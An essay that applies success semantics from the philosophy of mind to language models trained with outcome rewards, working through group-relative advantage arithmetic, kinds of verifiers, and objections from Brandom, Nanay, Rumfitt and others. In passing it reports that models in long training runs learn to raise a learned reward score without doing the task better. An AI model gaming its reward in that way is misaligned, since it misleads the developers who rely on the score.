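# Success semantics and outcome rewards: can being rewarded for results give an AI's beliefs their truth conditions?

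## Beliefs, truth conditions and training by outcome

Success semantics is a theory in the philosophy of mind about what makes a belief true or false. It says a belief is true under whatever condition makes the actions it prompts succeed, where an action succeeds when it fulfils the agent's desires. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched the idea in 1927, and J. T. Whyte turned it into a full theory in the early 1990s.

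Since 2024, the companies that build large language models have trained them by rewarding results. The model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training makes attempts like the ones that passed more likely. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the first models to use the method successfully, and says that the rest of the industry soon followed. If success in action gives a belief its truth condition, as success semantics claims, then rewards for success might give truth conditions to states inside a model, perhaps in a way that training on text does not.

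### What a belief is about

Someone who believes that today is sunny might hang the washing outside. The belief's content is what the person believes, which is that today is sunny. Its truth condition is how the world must be for the belief to be true, which here means that it must be sunny today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) uses the same belief to point out that its truth depends both on the weather and on its being a belief about sunshine. If the person had instead believed that today is hot, that belief could have been false on a sunny day in January.

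Something in the person's head also has to carry the content, presumably a pattern of activity among neurons. Philosophers call this the vehicle. Ramsey's *Facts and Propositions* (1927) opens with a similar division. When I judge that Caesar was murdered, there are "mental factors", such as my present state of mind or the words and images in it, and "objective factors", such as Caesar and his murder. In a language model, the candidate vehicles are the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a text. Researchers can read those numbers directly, but it is much harder to establish whether they have content, and what content.

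A naturalistic theory of content tries to explain how a pattern of neurons can be about something, such as the weather, without assuming aboutness. It can appeal to causes, effects, dispositions and histories. It can't appeal to meaning, reference or desire unless it explains them too, since desires also have content. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes explaining why a state has any content from explaining why it has one content and not another. The theory must also allow for error, because a state that could never be false on a cloudy day would not be the belief that today is sunny.

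It is hard to give an account of meaning that allows for error. Suppose a state means whatever causes it. Joan sees a small fox and thinks there is a cat. Because a small fox caused her state, the state means "a cat or a small fox", so she has made no mistake. The same reasoning would rule out every other mistake.

In success semantics, a belief's truth condition depends on what the belief leads to. Together with a desire for dry clothes, the belief about sunshine leads its owner to hang the washing outside. This works on a sunny day, but on a wet day the same belief leads to the same action and the clothes stay wet, so the theory allows for false beliefs. A single action isn't enough to fix the truth condition, since the washing would also dry on a windy grey day. But with other desires, the same belief would lead its owner to sunbathe or charge a solar lamp, and sunshine is the condition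 under which all these desires would be satisfied.

### Learning to predict text

A language model is first trained as a base model, which learns only to predict text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39, and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.11. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss. NVIDIA repeated this over 20 trillion tokens for the model described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). The loss doesn't directly depend on whether a sentence is true, so the model is trained to predict false sentences in the text in the same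 way as true ones, although knowing facts often helps with prediction.

### One step of training by outcome

Developers usually fine-tune the base model on worked examples before they introduce any reward, though *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a version, R1-Zero, that went straight from text prediction to rewards. Once training uses rewards, the model counts as a policy, a mapping from what an agent observes to what it does. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the observation as the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action as the choice of the next token.

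Lambert's example prompt asks for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20, which is 77. The training program has the model attempt the question several times, and the attempts differ because the model picks tokens partly at random. Suppose it makes eight attempts, and two end in 77. Among the other six, some count 1 as a prime and get 78, and others forget the 2 and get 75.

A verifier then computes the outcome reward for each attempt. For a question like this, it can be a few lines of code that pull out the final answer, which the model has to put in a marked box, and compare it with 77. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0. The working does not affect the score.

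The raw score is not yet what changes the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the now common step of comparing each attempt with the others in its group, which spares developers from training a second large model to estimate how well an attempt should have gone. The result is the group-relative advantage:

A = (R − mean) / std

Here R is the attempt's own reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. With two successes in eight, the mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is the square root of 0.1875, or about 0.433. This average divides by the size of the group, as the formula in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) does. Each success therefore gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58.

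The procedure then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the two successful attempts more probable and those in the six failures less probable, each in proportion to its advantage. Two mechanisms keep the change small. One limits how much a single update can gain by shifting the probabilities, and the other penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. The cycle then repeats with new prompts. In the R1-Zero run, each step covered 32 questions with 16 attempts at each. Over 10,400 steps, the model's average accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

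The same arithmetic for other groups of eight shows where the learning comes from:

| Successes out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

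A rare success gets a large advantage. But when all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so R − mean is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to make the result 0 rather than undefined. With zero advantage, the model learns nothing about the task from that group. *DAPO* (2025) reports that all-correct groups become more common as training goes on. It discards those prompts, along with the ones that always fail, and keeps sampling until the batch contains only groups with mixed results.

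So the method needs at least an occasional success. It also rewards lucky successes the same as well-earned ones, because every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty* describes a geometry problem that required several steps with parallel lines and angles. The model wrote only the boxed answer 40, with no reasoning, and received full reward because the answer was right.

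### What the verifiers check

Current training uses four main kinds of checked outcome. For code, the verifier runs the model's program. Lambert's example is a Fibonacci function, which must return 0 for 0, 1 for 1 and 55 for 10. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's account of two more recent models, describes 2,847 competition problems on which a solution scores 1 if it earns full credit on the tests and 0 otherwise.

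Mathematical answers are checked in the same way as the sum of primes above, although the comparison is not always so mechanical. For one of its training runs, NVIDIA had another language model judge whether the answers were correct.

A tool call is a structured request that the model writes and other software carries out, for instance to crop an image or search a set of company filings. NVIDIA trained one model on visual questions that were nearly impossible to answer without such tools. Most of the reward came from getting the answer right, and malformed or duplicate calls reduced the reward.

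Completed tasks are the longest of the four. The model works in a sandboxed computer for up to two hours, running commands, fixing software or searching for information, and the reward depends on the outcome of the whole attempt.

Rewards for human approval differ from all of these because the score comes from a model of which responses people prefer, so it measures how good an answer seems rather than whether it passed a check. DeepSeek avoided such learned scores for reasoning tasks because it found that models in long training runs learn to raise the score without doing the task better. Most developers nevertheless use both kinds of reward, and NVIDIA mixes them in a single stage of training. The difference need not show up plainly in test results, so higher scores alone will not prove that outcome rewards do something special for content. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that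 training on ordinary chat prompts with a preference model improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics with a verifier.

A lot of what a model writes falls outside all four kinds. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call data unverifiable when no reasonably simple automatic procedure can check the answer. Their main example is a long mathematical proof in ordinary prose.

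### The argument from reward to content

Put the theory and the training method together and an argument suggests itself:

1. A belief's content is the condition under which actions based on it succeed.
2. Outcome rewards define success for the model.
3. Whether an attempt succeeds depends on how the world is.
4. So outcome rewards tie the model's internal states to the world, and give those states truth conditions.

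Each of these premises is disputed. Premise 1 is success semantics, which rests on Ramsey's principle, the claim linking true belief to successful action. Defenders of the theory have revised it several times to meet objections. In *Still Unsuccessful*, González de Prado Salas (2018) examines the revisions by Nanay and by Dokic and Engel and concludes that the main problems remain.

Premise 2 faces a problem because success, in the theory, means fulfilling the agent's own desires. An outcome reward is a number that a training program uses to adjust weights. The model need not observe it, and it is no longer there once training ends. A sceptic will say that the reward reflects what the designers wanted, or only what their verifier checked, and that the model wanted nothing. The natural reply is that reward, like satisfaction in an animal, makes whatever led to it more likely to happen again.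 Whether that is enough for the model to have a desire depends on what a desire is as well as on what models are like.

Premise 3 looks safe when a program has to run on a real machine. It looks weaker for the sum of primes, where success consists in matching a stored number and nothing outside the computer could change the right answer. Searching for information raises a different problem. *Autonomous Research Agents (2026)*, a survey of AI systems that do research, notes that when the verifier relies on an old saved copy of the web, it rewards the model for confidently retrieving outdated facts. Success then depends on the saved copy, which may no longer match the world.

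Someone who accepts all three premises can still resist the conclusion. The verifier scores a whole attempt, which may run to thousands of tokens and involve many internal states, and the score does not show which state's truth made the attempt succeed. Two different contents may also fit the record of rewards equally well (indeterminacy of content). Finally, the model has learned from trillions of tokens of text before its first reward, so the states that reward strengthens may already have had their content. In that case, the reward selects among existing contents rather than creating them.

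## Ramsey's principle and Whyte's theory of belief content

Ramsey introduced the idea in his half of a 1927 symposium with Moore, using the example of a chicken that has stopped eating a certain sort of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with them. People might say that the chicken believes the caterpillars are poisonous, and mean only that it avoids them because of those experiences. Ramsey thought that a pragmatist account could well be right for beliefs of this kind. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful if they are poisonous, and otherwise the chicken misses a meal. So he suggested that a set of actions might count as a belief that p if those actions are useful when p holds and only then, and that the belief is true if p.

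On this suggestion the belief is simply the behaviour, and Ramsey took it no further. He preferred to discuss beliefs that people express in words, images or other symbols and consciously assert or deny. He noted that believing that p in this way does not always lead to the same action, and may lead to no action at all unless other conditions hold.

Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, therefore calls it a radical change to extend the idea to every belief, as Whyte did. That is fair to the 1927 paper, but Ramsey was already moving the same way in *On Truth*, a book he drafted between 1927 and 1929 and never finished. In a passage that Rumfitt (2016) quotes in *Tempered Pragmatism*, Ramsey says that to call someone a believer that the earth is flat is partly to say what he would think or say, and partly how he would behave. Ramsey's rough rule was that people do whatever would have the most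 satisfactory consequences if their beliefs were true.

### Whyte's formula

Whyte's 1990 formula applies to all beliefs. He identified a belief's truth condition with whatever "guarantees the fulfilment of any desire" when someone does what the belief and the desire would jointly lead her to do.

Papineau (1993), in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, sets out the everyday thought behind it by comparing two explanations. If someone wants a result and believes that a certain action will produce it, that explains why she acts. To explain why she also gets the result, we have to add that her belief was true. Whyte and Papineau use this second explanation to identify the belief's truth condition, which is whatever has to hold for the explanation to work.

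Dokic and Engel (2004) point out in *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated* that the word "any" matters because the truth condition has to stay the same whatever the agent wants. The word "would" extends the principle to actions that nobody takes, so a belief about a distant part of the universe can have a truth condition even if it never guides anyone's behaviour. That truth condition is the condition under which acting on the belief would succeed.

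The formula has to pick out the least demanding condition that guarantees success. If sunshine guarantees that the washing will dry, then so does sunshine on a Tuesday, but the belief is not about Tuesdays. The formula also has to cover a type of belief over many occasions, because a false belief sometimes leads to success by luck. González de Prado Salas describes a traveller who wrongly thinks that the four o'clock train leaves at five, but catches it because his watch is an hour fast. His belief is still false, since acting on it with an accurate watch would make him miss the train.

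Dokic and Engel add that the formula applies only to full beliefs. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.5 may stay at home to avoid a wet picnic. This succeeds whether or not it rains, so its success doesn't show what the belief is about. They therefore ask what would guarantee success if the person fully believed that it would rain.

### Why one action is not enough

Hardly any action comes from one belief alone. A person who goes to the kitchen for cookies believes that they are in the cupboard, that the cupboard is in the kitchen, and probably much else. If the trip succeeds, the success does not show how much each belief contributed. The philosopher Simon Blackburn, whom Nanay quotes, writes that even an agent who is right about one thing may have "an indefinite amount of rubbish in her head" that leads her astray.

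Mellor once suggested considering only actions that a single belief produces by itself. Papineau replies that only beliefs of the form "doing this will bring about that" can produce actions by themselves. All other beliefs influence action by leading, through inference, to beliefs of this form, so the restriction would leave most beliefs without an account of their content.

Papineau's own solution treats the whole set of an agent's beliefs like simultaneous equations. In Nanay's illustration, belief B1 combines with B2 and B3 to produce one action, with B4 and B5 to produce a second, and with B6 and B7 to produce a third. The content of B1 is the condition that guarantees the first action's success if B2 and B3 are true, the second's if B4 and B5 are true, and the third's if B6 and B7 are true. The other beliefs get their contents in the same way and at the same time, each from all the actions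 it helps to produce.

A software agent makes a convenient worked case. Suppose it looks after a company's servers, and one of the logs it reads gives bare times such as 14:30, with no time zone. A state inside the agent, S for short, makes it treat those times as UTC, the standard from which the world's time zones count their offsets. According to the log, a backup finished at 14:30. The agent has three goals:

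- Report the finishing time to an office that is five hours behind UTC, in the office's own time. The agent subtracts five hours and writes 09:30.
- Sound an alarm two hours after the backup finished. The agent sets an alarm clock, which runs on UTC, for 16:30.
- Merge the log with another, whose times are in UTC, so that all the entries are in the right order. The other log has an entry at 14:10, and the agent puts it before the backup.

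Whether these actions succeed depends on the log's clock, the office, the alarm clock and the other log. Where the table mentions only the log, the other three are as described above.

| How things stand | Report | Alarm | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in UTC | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Log one hour ahead of UTC | fails | fails | fails |
| Log one hour behind UTC | fails | fails | succeeds |
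| Log one hour ahead, office only four hours behind | succeeds | fails | fails |
| Log in UTC, office only four hours behind | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Log in UTC, alarm clock ten minutes fast | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
| Log in UTC, other log in office time | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

The merge alone would be a poor guide to what S is about, because it comes out right whenever the log is less than twenty minutes ahead of UTC or behind it by any amount. The report requires more accuracy, but it depends on the difference between two clocks. In the fourth row, the log and the agent's figure for the office are both wrong by an hour, and the two errors cancel, as they did for the traveller with the fast watch. The alarm exposes the error because it doesn't involve the office.

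In each of the last three rows, the log is in UTC but one action still fails because of something the other two don't depend on. The three actions have the log in common. If the office, the alarm clock and the other log are as the agent takes them to be, the condition "the log times are in UTC" guarantees that all three actions succeed, and no weaker condition does.

However, all three actions depend only on how clocks compare with one another, so the equations have a second solution. Suppose someone interprets S as "the log is an hour ahead of UTC" and shifts the agent's other beliefs by the same hour, so that the office is four hours behind UTC and the alarm clock and the other log are both an hour ahead of it. If all of these beliefs were true, 09:30 would still be the right time for the report, the alarm would go off two hours after the backup, and the merged entries would be in order.

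Adding a fourth goal rules out the shifted interpretation. Suppose the agent also wants a bell to ring at noon UTC and sets the same alarm clock for 12:00. If that clock were an hour ahead, the bell would ring at 11:00 UTC, so the shifted interpretation no longer guarantees success. But this works only because the goal is about UTC. Part of the content of S has come from the content of a desire, which the example simply stipulated.

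### The circle of belief and desire

The obvious way to explain what a desire is about mirrors the account of belief. As Papineau puts it, a desire's satisfaction condition is the result that actions based on the desire are bound to bring about if the beliefs behind those actions are true.

The accounts of belief and desire now depend on each other. Finding out what a belief is about requires knowing what would satisfy the desires it works with, which in turn requires knowing when the beliefs are true. *Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions* points out the same dependence in Whyte's theory. Papineau compares the position to solving a single equation with two unknowns, because both accounts express the single claim that actions based on true beliefs satisfy the desires behind them.

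Wrong solutions are easy to construct. Ann wants tea, believes that the tea is in the left-hand tin, and opens that tin. Suppose an interpreter instead takes her to want coffee and to believe that the coffee is in the left-hand tin. If that belief were true, she would get coffee by opening the tin, so this interpretation also satisfies the principle. Papineau makes the general point that if one assignment of contents satisfies the principle, so does any other that swaps what the names and predicates stand for, provided that it makes the same swap in beliefs and desires.

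Something else therefore has to fix the content of at least some desires. Papineau says that a desire is for the result it was selected for producing, either by evolution or by individual learning. Whyte begins with basic desires, whose content he hopes to fix without mentioning beliefs. Dokic and Engel argue that no independent account of desire is possible. Mellor, as Rumfitt quotes him, accepts the circularity and calls beliefs, desires and actions a "package deal", no more troubling than the way Newtonian force and mass define each other. That comparison doesn't seem to help with Ann's tin. Physicists have laws for particular forces, such as gravity, as well as the general relation between force and mass, whereas the belief-desire principle on its own doesn't settle whether Ann's belief and desire are about tea or coffee.

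### Truth, usefulness and causes

Success semantics is about what gives a belief its truth condition, and it leaves open what it is for that condition to hold. This makes it a different kind of theory from pragmatism about truth, which people sometimes sum up as the view that "true" means "useful". That summary is unfair even to William James. In a 1907 passage that *awareness of belief* quotes, James accepts that truth is agreement with reality and says that the dispute is over what "agreement" means.

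Ramsey separated the question of what truth is from the question of what makes a state a belief that p. In the 1927 paper, "it is true that Caesar was murdered" means no more than that Caesar was murdered, so the hard problem is what makes a state the judgement that Caesar was murdered. *On Truth* instead gives a definition, which Rumfitt (2014) defends in *Truth and Meaning*: a belief is true if it is a belief that p, and p. Usefulness isn't part of this definition, but Ramsey needed it, or something like it, to say what makes a state a belief that p, because an answer in terms of truth would have made the definition circular.

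A belief can be useful and still be false under success semantics. Papineau considers the belief, just before an unavoidable fight, that one will not be hurt. Evolution may have disposed people to believe this even when it is unlikely, because the belief stops them flinching. If "true" meant "useful", a soldier's belief that he would not be hurt would be true if it made him fight well, even if he was wounded. Papineau then imagines a coward who wants above all to stay unscathed. Someone persuades him that he will come to no harm, so he joins the battle and gets hurt. His belief led him to act in a way that frustrated his desire, which would have been satisfied if he had not been hurt. The belief therefore has its ordinary truth condition and is false.

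Ramsey's readers still disagree about how much of a pragmatist he was. He wrote the 1927 paper under the influence of the American pragmatist C. S. Peirce, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey*. *Reclaiming Pluralism from the Truth Pluralist* (Misak 2026) defends a pragmatist account of truth itself and traces its roots to Peirce and Ramsey.

Success semantics also differs from theories on which a state is about whatever normally causes it. Dokic and Engel think that most theories of representation focus on how a state arises and neglect how the rest of the system uses it. Suppose the software agent normally enters S because a settings file contains the line "timezone: UTC". A causal theorist then has to explain why S is about the log's clock and not about the line in the file. On Whyte's theory, S is not about the file, because the agent meets its goals when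 the log is in UTC, whatever the file contains.

Rumfitt thinks that this goes too far the other way. Someone who can plainly see that the street is dry might pretend that it is raining and act accordingly, but nobody would say that he believes it. A belief has to respond to evidence, so its causes should count as well as its effects. A defender of Whyte could answer that a pretender doesn't usually act as if it were raining for every purpose he has. But this only helps to separate belief from pretence, and does not show that evidence has no part in fixing what a belief is about.

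### Mellor's pub and Blackburn's names

Mellor tried to state the theory without using the notion of truth. His main example, which Rumfitt reports, is a walk to the pub. Mellor believes that the pub is open, wants a cider, and goes. Whether he gets one also depends on other conditions, such as the pub having cider and his being able to walk there. So he says that the pub's being open is necessary and sufficient for his getting the cider "in its circumstances", which means given all these other conditions, known or unknown.

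The same is true of the pub's having cider, so this one trip doesn't distinguish the two beliefs. Mellor distinguishes them by noting that only the belief that the pub is open would also send him there for a beer. A belief's content is then the condition P such that all the actions the belief helps to cause succeed, in their circumstances, if and only if P.

Rumfitt asks which circumstances these are. If they are defined as the ones in which the man gets a cider if and only if the pub is open, the theory is true by definition and therefore empty. Mellor needs an independent description, and Rumfitt finds one implicit in the essay. On this description, the circumstances are those in which the belief and the desire are each necessary, and jointly sufficient, for the walk. The man must then have a real craving that only cider will satisfy, and must also believe that he has money, that the pub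 has cider, and so on. But the pub may still be open and he may get no cider, because he has no money and doesn't know it. Or the pub may be shut and he may get a cider anyway, because a friend in the car park hands him a bottle. Rumfitt concludes that Mellor's theory is either empty or false.

His two cases are not equally damaging to Papineau and Whyte. The penniless drinker has a false belief about his money, and Papineau sets such cases aside by assuming that the agent's other beliefs are true. Mellor can't do this without bringing back the notion he wanted to avoid. The gift in the car park counts against the "only if" in Mellor's version, but Whyte claims only that true beliefs guarantee success, which allows false beliefs to succeed by luck. Mellor kept the two-way link in his late work on conditionals, where he and Bradley consider an agent who believes that a result will follow if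 she acts and will not follow if she doesn't. They say that her action succeeds if and only if her beliefs are true, which is hard to deny when the beliefs are that specific.

Blackburn gives up the guarantee, partly because unforeseen obstacles can defeat an agent whose beliefs are all true, and asks instead what explains success when it occurs. He also starts with the parts of a belief, which are like the names in a sentence. This makes it easier to handle sentences that people rarely or never use. As González de Prado Salas quotes him, a part "a" refers to a thing if actions based on vehicles containing "a" typically succeed, when they do, at least partly because of something about that thing. Suppose that S contains a part that also occurs in the agent's other states about the same log. When the reports, alarms and merges that draw on those states succeed, they do so partly because of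 something about that log, so the part refers to it.

The word "typically" is meant to exclude flukes. González de Prado Salas doubts that Blackburn can say which successes are flukes without already knowing what the states are about, since counting the common cases isn't enough. A second difficulty is that many things help to explain any success. When a bird catches an insect, gravity and the state of the air are part of a full explanation, but the bird's state presumably isn't about either. Blackburn suggests looking for what explains this success in contrast to others, which would remove conditions that every action needs. González de Prado Salas replies that some conditions are common to everything the bird does about flying insects but not to everything it does. The state of the air may matter whenever the bird hunts a fly but not when it goes after a worm under water, so the contrast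 would leave the air in the content of the bird's state about the fly.

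## Does true belief guarantee success? The standard objections

Solving for all of an agent's beliefs together, like simultaneous equations, accounts for actions that fail because some other belief is false. But an action can also fail when the agent has no false beliefs. In Nanay's version of the cookie example, the cookies are in the cupboard and the cupboard is in the kitchen, just as the person believes, but the cupboard door is locked. She gets no cookies, even though she has no false belief about the lock, because she has never thought about it.

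The philosopher Robert Brandom made this objection to Whyte in 1994. Dokic and Engel quote his remark that "ignorance is no less a threat than error" to the promised success. They illustrate it with a glass glued to a table. A person who tries to lift the glass doesn't believe that it is stuck, but she may not believe that it isn't, either. John Perry gives a similar example about gravity. Someone who reached for a drink in space might get the water all over her face, yet people who drink successfully on Earth don't seem to need a belief about how strong gravity is.

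A defender could accept the result and include everything that success requires in the truth condition, so that the belief about the cookies would be partly about locks. Dokic and Engel think Ramsey would have been content with this. They agree with it as far as it goes, but they also want truth conditions to match what people ordinarily take their beliefs to be about. Without that match, the theory loses much of its interest, because it was supposed to explain why the belief is about cookies.

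### No-impediment beliefs

Whyte instead says that whenever people act, they also believe that nothing will block the action, since otherwise they wouldn't bother. This no-impediment belief is false when the door is locked, so there is still a false belief behind the failure.

Brandom replies that this rescues the principle by making it trivial. Someone could claim that S, the state that makes the software agent treat a log's times as UTC, really means "today is Tuesday". They could then pair S with the no-impediment belief "if today is Tuesday and my other beliefs are true, sending 09:30 will give the office the right time". If all these beliefs are true, the report must be right. Since a similar belief can be written for any content, we can't use the guarantee of success to work out what S means.

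A no-impediment belief also needs a truth condition of its own. Whyte identifies a belief's truth condition by looking for what the success conditions of all the actions based on it have in common. If everything a person does is based on one general belief, "nothing will stop me", those success conditions have very little in common. Fetching cookies requires an unlocked cupboard, for example, but posting a letter doesn't. Brandom and, later, Anandi Hattiangadi therefore objected that the method gives the belief too little content to ensure that any particular action succeeds.

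In 1997 Whyte replied that each action has its own no-impediment belief, of the form "if my other beliefs are true and I do this, I will get what I want". This belief has a definite truth condition, but we read it off the belief's form, without comparing actions. González de Prado Salas points out that another part of Whyte's reply misses Brandom's point, because Whyte asks how merely having certain beliefs could make an action succeed, while Brandom was asking about those beliefs being true.

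González de Prado Salas still thinks the charge of triviality is too quick, because comparing several actions can be informative even if the principle is trivial for each one. For example, it can rule out the Tuesday interpretation. If the beliefs behind a report must be true in exactly the circumstances in which it succeeds, S can't mean that today is Tuesday, because the agent's reports also succeed on Wednesdays. This answer depends on discounting successes due to luck, but it gives Whyte a reply to Brandom.

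### Nanay's dilemma

Nanay argues that Whyte has no good account of what a no-impediment belief is. Whyte requires the belief both to motivate the action and to guarantee its success, and Nanay considers these requirements separately.

Suppose first that a no-impediment belief is whatever belief a person needs to be motivated to act. Someone who believed that the cupboard was locked wouldn't go to it, but this shows only that she must lack that belief. She can lack it without believing that the cupboard is unlocked. Even if motivation does require some positive belief, it needn't be a belief that the action will succeed, because people often try things that they think have only a chance of working. If the belief is only that the action has a chance of working, its truth doesn't guarantee success.

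The alternative is to define the no-impediment belief as whatever belief, added to the others, would guarantee success. Then the guarantee is true by definition, which makes Whyte's theory vacuous. Nanay concludes that Whyte has to give up no-impediment beliefs, and therefore his version of success semantics.

There may be a position between the two. In *Conditionals*, Mellor and Bradley (2022) discuss a passenger deciding whether to pay extra to fly first class. She believes that she will fly first class if she pays and won't if she doesn't, and these beliefs help cause her decision. On their account, to believe "if P then Q" is to be disposed to infer Q from P, and the belief is true if in the circumstances that disposition wouldn't lead from a true belief to a false one. The truth of the passenger's beliefs would then depend on the density of the atmosphere, the airline's pricing, the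 free seats and whether the plane takes off, none of which she needs to have thought about.

Such a disposition would do both of Whyte's jobs. It helps to motivate the action, and its truth condition covers every obstacle without the agent having to list them. It is also more than the lack of a belief in obstacles, because someone who only lacked that belief wouldn't infer that she was going to get the cookies. Mellor and Bradley set aside people who act on a chance and consider only agents who are certain, which they regard as a common case. They add that a real chance of the flight being grounded doesn't make the passenger's belief false, so long as the plane would in fact take off.

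But they define a safe inference in terms of true and false beliefs, so they take for granted what "I pay extra" and "I fly first class" mean. That is reasonable in a theory of conditionals, but a theory of what beliefs are about can't use their definition without first explaining the beliefs on either side of the "if".

### Implicit beliefs

Dokic and Engel defend the guarantee by comparing action with knowledge. Someone who looks out of the window and sees rain knows that it is raining. The same experience puts her in a position to know that her eyes are working properly, even if she has never considered whether they are. Dokic and Engel call this implicit knowledge, and they think acting supplies it too. If someone is intentionally doing something, she at least implicitly knows that there is nothing to prevent her from doing it. Lifting a glass, for example, puts her in a position to know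 that nobody has glued it down. She needn't work this out beforehand, and thinking about it while acting would only distract her.

González de Prado Salas objects that this covers the wrong cases. By "doing" something, Dokic and Engel mean succeeding in it, so their principle gives the agent implicit knowledge only when the action succeeds. But the problem cases for Whyte's principle are those where the action fails. González de Prado Salas imagines someone who fills a flask with water, sets off, and later finds that it has a hole in it. Her experience of failing to drink doesn't justify a belief that the flask has no hole, so she lacks the false implicit belief that the defence needs to explain her failure. The logic of this objection seems right to me, whether or not Dokic and Engel's account of knowledge is correct.

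They also suggest a way to avoid this objection. People may perceive a glass as something they can drink from, and that perception would be mistaken if the glass were stuck to the table or its contents were too hot. When the action fails, this mistaken perception could be the missing error.

### Obstacles that every action shares

González de Prado Salas argues that even if agents do somehow represent the absence of every obstacle, the theory still can't separate the content of an ordinary belief from all those extra conditions.

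His example is the belief that the water in a pot is boiling. Someone who acts on it by cooking fresh pasta will fail if the pasta is rotten. Rotten pasta doesn't affect someone who uses the water to calibrate a thermometer to 100°C, so comparing the two actions removes the pasta from the belief's content. The comparison also removes salt, because enough of it raises the boiling point and spoils the calibration but doesn't harm the pasta. Very low air pressure, however, ruins both actions, because the water then boils at a much lower temperature. A third action might remove air pressure from the content, but somebody could also knock the pot over just after the pasta or the thermometer goes in. However many actions we compare, they may still share some obstacle.

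The software agent has the same problem. Its report, alarm and merge all use the backup's entry in the log, so all three go wrong if someone has altered that entry. The method of comparison would therefore make S mean that the log is in UTC and that nobody has tampered with it. Labelling the log's time column "UTC" could distinguish these two conditions, because the label would be correct even if one entry had been altered. But the agent may have no disposition to label columns.

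That part of the argument is more serious, because an agent's dispositions are limited. González de Prado Salas remarks that someone in the eleventh century could have had beliefs about chairs without being able to conceive of using one in zero gravity. We could credit her with extra dispositions, but different ways of extending them would give her beliefs different contents, and the theory gives us no basis for choosing among them. Subtracting the conditions that the agent's unrelated actions also require doesn't work either, because it may leave some obstacles in place and it removes any part of the belief's real content that other beliefs share.

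He allows one exception. The belief that a particular action will succeed in the present circumstances is true exactly when the action succeeds, so no obstacle can make the action fail while the belief is true. But "I can drink from this glass" is a very different belief from "this glass contains water", and the theory was meant to cover both.

This problem doesn't favour the main rivals of success semantics. As González de Prado Salas notes, theories that explain a state's content by its evolutionary history or usual causes also have trouble separating that content from background conditions. The leftover condition means that success semantics no longer gives the exact truth condition that Whyte promised, but it doesn't make the content arbitrary. S still has to do with the log and UTC, and Tuesday is still excluded.

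Blackburn appeals to what explains success, so an unexpected lock is no counterexample to his version. But this doesn't restore the guarantee of success, because what counts as the explanation depends on who is asking. Someone studying flight might explain a bird's catch by the state of the air, while someone else might leave out even the insect's path, which the bird presumably does represent. González de Prado Salas doubts that there is a principled way to choose between such explanations, but he doesn't present this as a decisive refutation.

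### How strong is the truth condition?

A separate difficulty is that a condition can guarantee success and still include irrelevant details. If sunshine is enough for an action to succeed, so is sunshine on a Tuesday, though the day makes no difference. *Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions* restates the principle with "sufficient for" in place of "guarantees". The truth condition has to be the weakest sufficient condition, so that it leaves out such details.

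But the weakest sufficient condition can include flukes. Suppose a colleague might be on hand to correct every mistake the agent makes about the log. With her help, the agent's actions would succeed even if the log were an hour off UTC. The weakest condition that suffices for success is then that the log is in UTC or the colleague is there to correct the mistakes, even though S isn't about the colleague.

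Nanay replaces the guarantee with a probability, though only for the simple states that directly guide an action. A correct state has to make success more likely than an incorrect one would:

P(success | C) > P(success | not C)

Here C is the proposed content. Many conditions pass this test, so a natural repair is to choose the condition that maximizes the difference between the two probabilities.

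The agent's report can serve as a test. Suppose that when the agent enters S, the log is in UTC 80% of the time, an hour ahead 10% of the time and an hour behind 10% of the time. The network is up 90% of the time, and no report arrives when it is down. A colleague checks reports 20% of the time and corrects any wrong time before the report goes out. These facts are independent, and everything else is as the agent believes.

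| Proposed content of S | Chance of success if it holds | Chance if it doesn't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in UTC | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Log in UTC, and today is Tuesday | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| Log in UTC, and network up | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Log in UTC, or colleague checking | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Network up, and either log in UTC or colleague checking | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The repair handles the addition of Tuesday well. Adding it leaves the chance of success at 0.90 but moves most of the agent's successes into the other column, so the difference becomes much smaller. But adding the network or the colleague increases the difference, and the last row has the largest difference because its condition covers exactly the cases in which the report succeeds. For a single action, some condition of this kind will always come out on top, since the difference cannot exceed 1.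 The repair therefore brings back both the obstacles and the flukes.

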